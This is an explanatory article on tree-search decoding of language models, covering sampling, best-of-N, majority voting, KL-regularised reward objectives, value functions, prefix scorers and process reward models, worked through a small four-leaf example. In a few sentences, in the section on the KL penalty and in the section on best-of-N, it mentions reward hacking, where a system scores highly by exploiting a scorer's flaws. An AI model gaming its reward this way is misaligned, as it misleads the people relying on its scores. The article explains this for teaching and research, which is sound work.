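# Tree-search decoding of language models: how guidance signals choose among possible outputs

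## How a language model's possible outputs form a tree

Tree-search decoding is a family of methods for choosing which text a language model produces. By default, a language model writes from left to right without revising earlier text. A tree-search method explores several possible continuations, compares them by a score called the guidance signal, and devotes further computation to the promising ones. The guidance signal may represent the chance that a calculation is correct, that a review is positive, or that a reader will like a reply. The model that proposes the continuations is called the base model, and its weights stay fixed during the search.

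### Tokens, probabilities and paths

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies only these probabilities, not a "best" next word. Picking a token is a separate decision, which decoding methods aim to make well.

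The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_d) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

All the texts that could follow a prompt form a tree. In *PPL-MCTS*, Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2021) describe the prompt as the root and each child node as its parent's text plus one token. The leaves are finished texts, and the other nodes are partial ones. A vocabulary of b tokens gives b nodes at the first level, b² at the second, and b^d at level d. In *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*, Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024) put typical vocabularies at about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Even at the lower figure, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token texts.

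Nearly all of these are gibberish with a probability close to zero, so the useful part of the tree is much narrower. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, point out that today's chat-tuned models are often overconfident, and that the usual rules for discarding improbable tokens leave only a few at each step. But even if just two tokens remain at each of a hundred steps, there are about 10^30 paths, and any method will visit only a tiny fraction of them.

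### A tree with four leaves

A very small tree can show most of what goes right and wrong in decoding. The first token is A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, the model continues with a1 or a2, each with probability 0.5, and after B, it continues with b1, with probability 0.9, or b2, with probability 0.1. Each finished text also has a reward, a number that comes from outside the model. A reward of 1 might mean that the answer is correct or that the text has the requested tone.

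| Finished text | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A-a1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 |
| A-a2 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
| B-b1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 |
| B-b2 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |

### Writing a single text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it takes A, which has probability 0.6, over B, which has 0.4. The next tokens, a1 and a2, are tied, and either one gives a text of probability 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore misses B-b1, which has probability 0.36. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable text because the probabilities of later tokens depend on earlier choices. The classic remedy is beam search, which carries several partial texts forward at once.

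Even if a search found the most likely text, that text would often be poor. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical one includes about ten tails. Aboulalaâ uses a coin like this to explain why the most probable text is not typical of human writing. It is the most predictable text, and in practice it tends to be bland, short or stuck in a loop.

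Most chat systems therefore draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the small tree, a random draw earns the reward 66% of the time (0.30 + 0.36). Pure sampling has a weakness of its own in long texts. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, which Aboulalaâ gives as a typical figure, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then builds everything that follows on it. Three adjustments are common:

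- Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A T below 1 favours the leading tokens.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to p, often 0.9 or 0.95.

None of these adjustments uses the reward. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A in the small tree rises from 0.6 to 0.69, the probability of B-b1 falls from 0.36 to 0.30, and the average reward falls from 0.66 to 0.65. Top-p sampling at 0.9 happens to remove b2, which raises the average to 0.70. If the rewards of b1 and b2 were swapped, top-p sampling would remove the only good text after B and lower the average.

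### Writing many texts and keeping one

Best-of-N uses the reward, or an estimate of it, to choose among complete responses. In the formal version in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the program draws N responses independently and returns the one that a reward model (a model that scores finished texts) rates highest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to each mathematics problem and ranked them with a learned verifier. If the scores are perfect, best-of-N fails in the small tree only when all N samples get no reward, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.34^N, which is 88% for two samples and 99% for four. Real scores are imperfect. According to the same survey, extra samples make the pool more likely to contain a right answer but don't ensure that the scorer picks it. With enough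 samples, the top-rated text may even be one that scores highly because of the scorer's mistakes.

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, needs no scorer. The program samples many solutions, reads off the final answer of each, and returns the most common answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares majority vote with taking the solution that has the highest reward-model score. Both methods use the same eight samples per problem, so they differ only in how they choose. A hybrid method adds up the scores of the samples that share each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

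Voting works only when different samples can give the same answer, which rules out essays and most conversation. It also picks the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If the four leaves of the small tree stand for four different answers, a vote over enough samples will pick B-b1 because its probability is 0.36, even if that answer earned no reward.

Both methods can still improve accuracy considerably. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the o1 model solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with a single sample per problem. A majority vote over 64 samples solved 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 samples with a learned score solved 93%. Scoring used about sixteen times as many samples as voting, so these results do not show that it is more accurate with the same number of samples.

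### Why the choice comes too late

At the first fork, half of the texts that begin with A earn the reward, compared with nine in ten of those that begin with B. B is therefore the better choice, but none of the four methods can use this information at the fork. Greedy decoding and random sampling choose by probability, which favors A. Best-of-N and majority vote compare only complete texts, so they can discard a bad text but can't redirect it partway through. By the time they compare their samples, 60% on average have gone through A.

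With two tokens and four leaves, this takes little computation. Now suppose that a text has ten forks like the first one, and that only the 0.4 branch leads to a good result each time. An independent sample takes the right branch at all ten with probability 0.4^10, or about once in 9,500 attempts. A program with a reliable score for unfinished texts (a value function) could try both branches at each fork, keep the better one, and reach a good result after twenty evaluations. The whole case for guided search rests on this difference, and its main weakness is that the difference depends on the value function being reliable.

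*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found many early mistakes of this kind when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Writing out its steps in a single pass, the model solved 4% of the games. A majority vote over 100 attempts solved 9%, and even counting a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts was correct gave only 49%. About 60% of the attempts had already failed after the first step, roughly the first three words (such as "4 + 9"), so everything the model wrote after that was wasted.

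Re-ranking a handful of candidate outputs is pointless if none of them is acceptable. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) asked GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, to complete 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Without guidance, the model never met all three requirements.

Independent samples also repeat one another. Two random draws from the small tree are the same text 31% of the time. Li and colleagues measured the repetition in code generation and found that the share of opening tokens that duplicated an earlier sample rose from about 11% to about 17% as they drew more samples. Their own method writes one greedy text, then goes back to the unexplored branch with the highest probability and finishes that one greedily too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a vote over eight such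 texts from a very small model scored 44.0%, against 39.0% for eight independent samples under the same rule for discarding tokens. Lowering the temperature closed part of that gap, raising independent sampling to 41.3%. The method avoids duplicates, but it ranks branches by how probable they are, not by how good the finished text is likely to be.

### Control, reasoning and alignment

Three words recur in this literature as names for what guided search should improve, and each has a narrower meaning than in ordinary use.

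Controllability means getting text with a chosen property. Yang and Klein define the task as generating text with an attribute that isn't already built into the base model, while leaving the model's output otherwise intact. For example, a translation from Spanish should become formal without losing the original meaning. Other common targets are a topic, an emotion, a positive or negative tone, and the absence of toxic language. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, give an example close to the small tree. The model must continue the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive way. The most likely next word is "bad", which leads to negative text. Their search chose "person" and reached a positive ending.

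Research on reasoning mostly uses mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. The reward then depends only on whether the result is right, so an output can be rewarded even if its argument is faulty and just happens to reach the correct number.

Alignment usually means that finished texts score highly for human preference. Researchers collect pairs of replies, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on the choices. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use comparisons of how helpful and harmless a chatbot's replies are. Writers on AI safety often use the word more broadly, to mean that a system has good aims and will act on them where nobody is checking. Guided search does not produce alignment in this broader sense, because it changes which of the base model's possible texts comes out but leaves the model's weights, and any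 dispositions they hold, unchanged.

### Where the methods came from

Early work, around 2021, aimed to control attributes of the generated text. Yang and Klein trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would have the wanted attribute, and used its predictions to reweight the options for the next token. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", their system wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme would fall on the tenth syllable. Two months later, *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) addressed a problem that reweighting does not solve: a left-to-right decoder can reach a point where every continuation scores badly, and it cannot revise what it has already written. The paper used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which returns repeatedly to promising nodes and was already known from game-playing programs. Chaffin and colleagues used MCTS that September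 to steer the tone of reviews and the emotion of tweets, and another group applied it to translation the same year. In 2023, research shifted to reasoning. Yao and colleagues made each node a whole step of thought, such as one equation or a short writing plan, and prompted the language model itself to rate the partial solutions.

From late 2024, developers trained models to do some of this exploration inside a single text. OpenAI released o1 in September, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in which it can detect a mistake and try another approach. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a similar result from a simple method. The developers rewarded a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct final answers and a fixed output format, and its single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME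 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority vote raised its accuracy to 86.7%, so sampling several texts still helped even after the model was trained to revise its reasoning within one. DeepSeek had also tried MCTS early in the project but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), gave it up partly because the value model needed to guide the search was too hard to train.

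## What a score for unfinished text should measure

Before developers train a value function, they have to decide what it should predict. Researchers use "value" for at least three different scores of a partial text, and a search may follow different branches depending on which score it uses. The right choice depends on the goal of the search.

### High reward, close to the base model

The usual goal is a high average reward from a distribution that stays near the base model's. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes the complete text y, and π(y) the probability that the guided system writes it. The KL divergence measures how far the guided system has moved:

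KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all complete texts, and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π concentrates on texts that the base model rarely writes. The objective subtracts it from the average reward:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The positive number β is the price of drift, and its inverse, 1/β, is the strength of the guidance.

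The penalty is needed because a reward covers only part of what people want from a text. A score for positive tone, for instance, may not measure grammar or relevance, which the base model has already learned. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, expect a model that drifts too far from the base model to get worse on other measures of performance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, add that the penalty limits reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by exploiting the scorer's flaws. But if the base model is nearly always wrong about something, the penalty helps preserve that error.

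In the small tree, a system that always writes B-b1 gets a reward of 1 at a divergence of log(1/0.36), or 1.02. A system that writes both successful texts, A-a2 and B-b1, in the base model's proportions also gets a reward of 1, but its divergence is only log(1/0.66), or 0.42, so it ranks higher under the objective.

### The reweighted distribution

The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to derive. Both terms of J(π) are averages over π, so they fit under one sum:

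J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the base probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all texts it adds up to some total Z, usually not 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* back into the sum turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π matches π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique best choice, and any other distribution falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to treat the problem as sampling, since a system that samples accurately from π* also nearly maximises the objective.

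*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and traces its use in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

Suppose the strength is 2 in the small tree, so β is 0.5. Each successful text gets a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, and each failed text gets a factor of 1. The total Z is 0.66 × 7.39 + 0.34, or 5.22. The probability of A-a2 rises from 0.30 to 0.42 and that of B-b1 from 0.36 to 0.51, while the combined probability of the two failures falls from 0.34 to 0.07. The average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.93, with a divergence of 0.22.

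The two successful texts have the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 30 to 36. As the strength grows, the probability of the failures approaches zero and π* approaches the base model conditioned on success, with probabilities of 0.455 for A-a2 and 0.545 for B-b1.

### From complete texts to single tokens

The formula for π* applies to complete texts, but a language model has to choose its first token before the rest exists. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call the target "non-causal" because the correct probability of an opening depends on every text that could begin with it.

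One number per node is enough to summarise that future. For a partial text s, let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the texts that the base model would write from s. Adding up the target probabilities of all the texts that begin with s gives π₀(s) W(s) / Z. Dividing this sum for s plus a token t by the same sum for s alone gives the probability of the next token:

π*(t | s) = π₀(t | s) × W(st) / W(s)

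The program multiplies each token's base probability by the W of the text it would produce, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if W is exact at every step, this produces an exact sample from π* without discarding or revising anything. Zhao and colleagues derive the same quantity under the name "optimal twist function". W equals exp(r/β) at a leaf, and at any other node it is the average of W over the next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities.

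At strength 2, W after A is 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.19, and W after B is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.6 × 4.19 = 2.52 for A and 0.4 × 6.75 = 2.70 for B, so the program picks B with probability 0.518. At the next fork, it picks a2 with probability 0.88 after A and b1 with probability 0.985 after B.

Each successful text ends up 1.42 times as likely as before, but the change is split differently between its tokens. For B-b1, the first token becomes 1.29 times as likely and the second 1.09 times. For A-a2, the first token becomes only 0.80 times as likely and the second 1.76 times. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the general rule that the logarithms of these factors add up to r/β − log Z. It also warns that a score for single tokens can be useful without obeying this rule, and that a final reward does not by itself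 determine how much credit each token deserves.

### Three quantities called value

The table gives three scores for the small tree at strength 2, and W is one of them. Mudgal and colleagues define value more simply, as the average reward if the base model writes the rest of the text. The classical theory of optimal decisions uses the highest reward that any continuation can reach.

| Score of a partial text | After A | After B | Goal it serves |
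|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward under the base model | 0.5 | 0.9 | Conditioning on success, or improving one token at a time |
| Expected exponentiated reward, W | 4.19 | 6.75 | Sampling from π* |
| Best reachable reward | 1 | 1 | Finding one text with the highest reward |

When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward is the chance of success. Multiplying each option's base probability by its chance of success gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. B then has a probability of 0.36/0.66, or 0.545, so it replaces A as the greedy choice. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the base model conditioned on success. It suits requirements that a text either meets or fails, such as the rhyme and metre in Yang and Klein's couplets. Acceptable texts keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

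The best reachable reward suits a search that needs only one excellent text. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a program with exact values for this score can follow the highest one at each step and always finish at a text with the maximum reward. But the score does not reflect how likely the base model is to write that text. In the small tree, it rates A and B equally, although success is much more common after B. With a real vocabulary, almost any opening has some high-reward continuation, however strange, so the score may do little to distinguish between early choices.

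Expected reward is a poor score for unfinished text when the aim is to find the output with the highest reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show why with a tree of binary choices. With twenty choices, starting with 1 guarantees a reward of about 0.002. Starting with 0 gives a reward of 1 if the last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is only about 0.001. Greedy search on expected reward therefore starts with 1 and ends with a reward of 0.002. Beam search does the same unless it keeps more than 512 partial texts. Random sampling in proportion to base probability times expected reward starts with 0 a third of the time, and then always reaches the reward of 1.

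The soft value β log W, studied in *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025), connects the three scores. It converts W back into units of reward. For very large β (weak guidance) it approaches the expected reward, and as β shrinks to zero it approaches the best reachable reward. At strength 2, the soft value is 0.72 after A and 0.95 after B, so each lies between the expected reward and the best reachable reward for its node.

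### Why expected reward gives a different answer

Mudgal and colleagues multiply each token's base probability by exp(λ × expected reward), where λ is the guidance strength, rather than by the expected reward itself. This rule comes from an objective for one token at a time, which is λ times the average gain in expected reward minus the KL divergence of that token's distribution from the base model's. They prove in Theorem 2.1, by the same kind of rearrangement as above, that the rule is the unique maximiser of this objective.

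At strength 2, the rule gives A a weight of 0.6 × exp(1), or 1.63, and B a weight of 0.4 × exp(1.8), or 2.42. The probability of B is then 0.597, compared with 0.518 under exact reweighting.

The difference comes from the tokens that follow. An expected reward of 0.5 after A is correct if the base model writes the rest without guidance. But the guidance continues, and at the next fork it raises the probability of a2 from 0.5 to 0.88. The average reward after A is therefore 0.88. The further divergence is 0.33, which carries a penalty of 0.16 when β is 0.5, so the net value of A is 0.72. The same calculation for B gives 0.985 − 0.03, or 0.95. These net values are called soft values. B leads by 0.24 in soft value, compared with 0.4 in expected reward, because the expected reward leaves out the guided system's ability to recover after A.

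Measuring divergence one token at a time is harmless in itself. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the divergence between two distributions over complete texts equals the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over texts from the guided system. The important difference is whether the choice of each token takes later divergences into account. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds the same difference in training, where a penalty on complete texts counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, whereas a token-level penalty counts only the token's own. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the one for complete texts.

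At strength 2, the difference between the two rules has little effect. The expected-reward rule gives an average reward of 0.943 at a divergence of 0.247, and exact reweighting can reach the same average at 0.235. At strength 0.5, the expected-reward rule and exact reweighting give B nearly equal probabilities, 0.449 and 0.444 respectively, but at strength 10 the probabilities are 0.973 and 0.545. At that strength the expected-reward rule rarely produces A-a2, even though it is a good text. As the strength increases further, the rule's divergence approaches 1.02, compared with 0.42 for exact reweighting.

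Guidance by expected reward can also lose reward. Zhou and colleagues give an example where the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so very strong guidance by expected reward always goes left and earns 0.1. Exact reweighting goes right and then picks the path that earns 1. Zhou and colleagues also state that exact reweighting has the lower divergence if the base model rarely goes left, but they count only the first fork. Picking the 5% path at the second fork adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the divergence. The claim therefore holds only if the base model goes right more than twenty times as often as it goes left.

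Zhou and colleagues used a small value model to guide Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, open language models with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Guidance by the soft value was more accurate than guidance by expected reward in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and its divergence was a third to a half as large. On GSM8K, Llama 3 solved 69.1% of the problems alone, 77.8% with expected reward at a divergence of 6.39, and 78.4% with the soft value at a divergence of 2.65. This fits the theory, which predicts wasted drift under strong guidance. However, Zhou and colleagues also train their value model differently, so the change from expected reward to soft value may not account for the whole gap.

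For a reward of 0 or 1, the correction requires no new model. If p is the chance of success from a node, then W = 1 + p × (exp(1/β) − 1), so a good estimate of p is enough to compute W. For graded rewards, the average is not enough, because two nodes with the same expected reward can have different values of W. Zhou and colleagues therefore predict the whole distribution of rewards from each node, which lets them change β later without retraining.

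### What an exact value function saves

A program can also sample from π* without any value function, by rejection. It writes a complete text with the base model, accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and starts again if it rejects it. The cost depends on how much more common the target makes some texts. Rohatgi and colleagues call the largest such ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient:

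C_seq = max π*(y) / π₀(y), over complete texts y

If the target is the base model conditioned on success, this is 1 divided by the chance of success. For the text with ten forks, where only the branch with probability 0.4 is good at each fork, it is 2.5^10, or about 9,500.

With exact values, the program can accept or reject each token as it comes. The cost then depends on the action-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio for a single step:

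C_act = max π*(t | s) / π₀(t | s), over partial texts s and next tokens t

At each of the ten forks, the probability of the good branch has to rise from 0.4 to 1, a ratio of 2.5, so the program needs 2.5 draws per fork on average, or 25 in all. In general, the work grows roughly with C_seq for complete texts and with C_act times the length for single tokens. If a text has 100 tokens and the target doubles the probability of each, C_act is 2 and C_seq is 2^100, about 10^30.

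The saving depends on length. Rohatgi and colleagues state that C_act never exceeds C_seq, but the small tree is a counterexample. Conditioned on success, its C_seq is 1/0.66, or about 1.5, while the probability of a2 after A doubles from 0.5 to 1, so C_act is 2. Rejecting complete texts takes little computation when two thirds of them are good.

No algorithm can in general get by with far fewer than C_seq texts if it can only draw texts from the base model and look up the rewards of complete ones. To prove this, Rohatgi and colleagues hide a random set of rewarded texts that makes up only 10/C of the base model's output, where C is a large number. An algorithm that checks fewer than C/40 texts will probably find none of them, so it will behave as it would if no text had a reward. But the target distribution puts at least 90% of its probability on the hidden set when those texts are rewarded,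 and at most 10% when no text is. The result assumes that partial texts carry no clues about the reward, though many real tasks do offer some, such as a line of code that already fails to compile.

### Why exact values are usually out of reach

By definition, W averages over every text that could follow. The small tree has only two such texts after each first token, but with a real vocabulary there are far too many to add up. Sometimes the structure of a task provides a shortcut, but no shortcut works in general. For example, if the base model picks symbols uniformly and the reward is 1 for texts that satisfy a logical formula, computing the exact value function amounts to counting the formula's solutions, which is a famously hard problem. *Transfer Q Star*, a 2024 paper on guided decoding, describes access to the optimal value function as a major obstacle to using the exact rule. It and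 most other practical methods therefore use approximations.

A program can estimate W by sampling some continuations and averaging their scores, but with strong guidance a rare success can dominate the average. Suppose that one continuation in 10,000 succeeds and that the strength is 10. A success then contributes exp(10), about 22,000, and a failure contributes 1, so the true W is about 3.2. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 continuations will contain no successes, and the estimate will be 1. The program would then make the token that leads to this node less than a third as likely as it should be, relative to the other candidate tokens. The best reachable reward is even harder to estimate from samples, because one unsampled continuation can change it from 0 to 1.

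## Where guidance signals come from and how they are trained

Estimating every node's value by sampling takes too much computation, so most systems use a score learned in advance. A neural network trained on the outcomes of many similar texts can rate a new partial text in a single pass. Other signals need no training, because they reuse a language model's own probabilities or run an outside program. Learned signals tend to fail when the partial texts in a search differ from the training data.

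### Attribute classifiers

An attribute classifier outputs the probability that a text has some property, such as a positive tone. Its training data are labelled, finished texts. To make a classifier work on unfinished text, Yang and Klein copied each finished text's label to all of its beginnings, so a positive review becomes a positive example at one word, at two words, and so on. If the labelled texts resemble what the base model writes, the classifier learns the probability that the model's continuation from each node will have the property, which is the quantity Bayes' rule requires. Otherwise, it learns the probability for continuations like those in the labelled texts.

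Mudgal and colleagues list two variants. GeDi trains separate networks for the presence and absence of the attribute and combines their outputs, while DIRECTOR trains the classifier together with the language model, which makes decoding faster.

A classifier can fail completely if the attribute is subtle and the labels are few. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) trained small classifiers for two tasks using Yang and Klein's method. For toxicity, they had more than 100,000 labelled prompts, and guidance lowered the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.152 to 0.128. For gender bias, they had 792 examples. They measured the bias as the distance between 0.5 and the probability of a female pronoun, averaged over 40 occupations, and it was 0.201 both with and without the classifier.

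### Reward models applied to partial text

A reward model outputs a number r for each complete reply. Training on pairs of replies that people have compared usually minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The network will also output a number for half a reply, but nothing in the training determines what that number means. For example, a film review that opens with "I expected to hate this" looks negative as a complete text, although the next words will probably be praise.

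*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats scoring unfinished text with a reward model as an approximation for tasks such as general question answering, where the text has no clear steps. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this approximation by replacing the value network in their tree search with a reward model. The share of texts with the requested positive tone fell from 86.7% to 81.0%. In the chatbot task, the same reward model also scored the finished replies. The average reward was 1.753 with the value network and 1.700 with the reward model, which was slightly worse than the 1.718 with no search.

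Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a Bradley–Terry model trained on complete mathematics solutions still gave useful guidance when scoring partial ones. Their search compared blocks of 4,096 tokens, so each partial solution contained much more evidence than a few words of a reply.

### The value network left over from reinforcement learning

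Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training language models on a reward, trains the language model alongside a value network, which predicts how much reward a partial text will go on to receive. Most developers keep only the language model after training, but Liu and colleagues used both.

During PPO, each token receives a small penalty, −β log(p(token) / p₀(token)), where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ is the probability under the original model. The last token also receives the reward for the complete text. If r_k is the total for token k, the return from token t onwards is

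G_t = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, summed over k from t to the last token

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later tokens. The value network learns by minimising the squared error (V(s_t) − G_t)².

With γ equal to 1, the value network left over from PPO predicts the final reward minus the drift penalties still to come, assuming the trained model writes the rest. If PPO had reached the ideal distribution π*, this prediction would be exactly the soft value. The network therefore fits the theory well, and it requires no extra training.

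Its weaknesses are mostly practical. Developers often don't save the network, and some alternatives to PPO, such as direct preference optimisation, never produce one. Some versions of PPO also rescale the rewards in each batch or change β during training without recording the final setting. The scores then have an unknown scale, so a program cannot correctly add the drift penalties to them. Liu and colleagues leave the penalties out of the search in that case and warn that this increases the risk of reward hacking.

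### Two ways to train a prefix scorer

Developers can also train a value function without changing the base model. Mudgal and colleagues call this value function a prefix scorer and train it to predict the expected reward under the base model. They compare two training methods. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y is a complete response, y^t is its first t tokens, and V is the prefix scorer's output.

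CD-FUDGE, named after Yang and Klein's method, uses regression on the final reward:

Loss = ½ Σ_t (V(x, y^t) − r(x, y))²

Every beginning of a response gets the reward of the whole response as its target. A single target may be far from the true value, but the average of many targets minimises the squared error. In the small tree, half of the sampled texts that begin with A earn a reward of 1, so the best score for A is 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, when the base model wrote the responses and certain regularity conditions hold, gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values as targets.

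CD-Q uses a different target, based on the Bellman identity, which states that the value of a node is the average value of its children:

Loss = ½ Σ_t (V(x, y^t) − v_t)²

v_t = Σ_z π₀(z | x, y^t) V(x, y^t, z) if the text is unfinished

v_t = r(x, y) if the text is finished

Here z runs over all possible next tokens. The target comes from the network's own current scores, but the program treats it as a fixed number during each update. In the small tree, the network first learns that b1 earns 1 and b2 earns 0, and the target for B then becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Over many updates, information about the reward moves from the leaves towards the root. The training texts can come from any source because the base model's probabilities supply the correct weights. However, the program must run the base model throughout training.

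CD-FUDGE is noisy because the training target for each partial response comes from one particular completion, which varies by chance. CD-Q averages over possible next tokens, but a wrong score at one node also distorts the targets of the nodes before it. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

CD-FUDGE and CD-Q were almost equally weak at predicting human preferences. Mudgal and colleagues measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to the reply that people had preferred. On test data, CD-FUDGE did so 62.9% of the time and CD-Q 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. They attributed the gap to noisy training data. The prefix scorers were also trained on the reward model's scores rather than on people's choices, and the reward model was itself wrong on 29% of the pairs. The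 test used complete replies, so it does not measure how well either scorer ranks unfinished ones.

### What a label on a reasoning step means

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem, the steps so far and the current step, and outputs the probability p_t that the current step is good. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual training loss, the cross-entropy summed over steps:

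Loss = −Σ_t [c_t log p_t + (1 − c_t) log(1 − p_t)]

The label c_t is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. To score a whole solution, a program has to combine the step scores, for instance by taking the lowest.

The formula does not define what makes a step good. In the Game of 24, for example, the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 have the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The opening step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. Its label for correctness would be 1, but its label for the chance of success would be 0. A mistaken step that the model later corrects would get the opposite labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model to predict both the correctness of the current step and the chance of reaching the right answer, using separate labels for each.

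**Human annotators.** *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A positive label means that a step is reasonable as well as correct, but it does not estimate the probability of success. The developers looked for solutions that were wrong but convincing, because obvious mistakes add little to the training of a process reward model (PRM). According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the current PRM ranked several attempts at each problem, and annotators labelled the highest-ranked wrong ones.

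Human labels are the most expensive, and their cost ruled out large-scale tests of these data collection choices. Their advantage is that they do not depend on how well a particular model would have finished the solution.

A program can label the steps of a solution without a person reading them. It cuts the solution off after a step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the correct answer. If three of five do, the step's soft label is 0.6. Its hard label is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise. The developers must know the correct answer and generate the completions. A ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 in total.

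These labels estimate the expected reward, which is what a search needs, but small samples make them noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.6, five completions will give a label of 0.4 or less about 32% of the time. If the true chance is only 0.1, at least one of eight completions will succeed about 57% of the time, making the hard label 1.

Some methods reduce the computation needed by looking only for the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM finds this step by binary search. It tests the middle of the solution, then continues in the half that should contain the error. A 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of 16. The search can miss the error if completions that start after it still reach the right answer.

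The labels also depend on the model that writes the completions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a model that reflects on its work may repair a wrong step, which gives that step too high a label. The size of the problem varies with the task and the labelling rule. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labelled each step by whether it raised the success rate enough. Its developers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46 of them (10%).

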